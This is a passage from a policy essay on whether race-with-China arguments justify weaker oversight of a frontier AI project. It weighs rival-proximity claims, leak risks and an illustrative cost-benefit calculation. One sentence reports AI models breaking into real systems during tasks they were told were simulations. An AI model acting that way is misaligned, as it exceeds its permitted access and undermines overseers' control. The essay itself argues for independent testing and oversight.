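Trump has used a version of this argument against tighter rules for private companies. In May 2026 he canceled the signing of an earlier draft of the testing order because he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Legislators also talk about AI as a race. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". That subtitle alone isn't a sign of capture, since Congress set up the committee to study competition with China.

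The argument deserves to be taken seriously. Oversight takes time, and the engineers who prepare testimony or help outside testers are often the ones the project can least spare. If a reckless state were a few months behind, a year's delay could be a disaster. An independent legislator could examine the evidence and decide to help.

But the second step of the argument is a factual claim that benefits the project, since a project that says its rival is close gets more money and fewer questions. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. The overseers should test the claim with evidence from intelligence agencies that don't depend on the project. The comparison with the atomic bomb may also mislead them. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

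The risk of leaks is a reason for a committee to keep its findings secret, but it doesn't excuse the committee from making them. The committee can reject a technical claim, withhold money and demand a new test without telling the public. Outside testers add some risk of leaks, but the committee can limit it by having a few testers with security clearances work inside the project's buildings.

Finishing first also helps a country only if it can control what it has built, so overseers who miss a control failure in order to save a month haven't helped their country. Anthropic's models broke into real systems while carrying out tasks they had been told were simulations. The consequences could be far worse if a more capable system with access to military networks did the same.

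The disagreement is about how the risks compare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that tough oversight lowers the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10 to 6 percent, but the delay raises the rival's chance of winning from 20 to 22 percent. Oversight is then worth having unless the rival's victory would be more than twice as bad as the accident. If the delay raised the rival's chance by eight points instead, oversight would be worth having only if the accident were more than twice as bad as the rival's victory.

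Reasonable people could disagree about those values even with perfect information. They would also disagree about the probabilities, most of which would come mainly from the project. Its staff know the model best, and they would probably have views about the rival and about how long each test would take. Independent tests could improve the estimate of how likely an accident is, and other intelligence agencies could improve the estimate of the rival's progress. Even a committee inclined to accept the case for partnership would need this outside evidence before it agreed.
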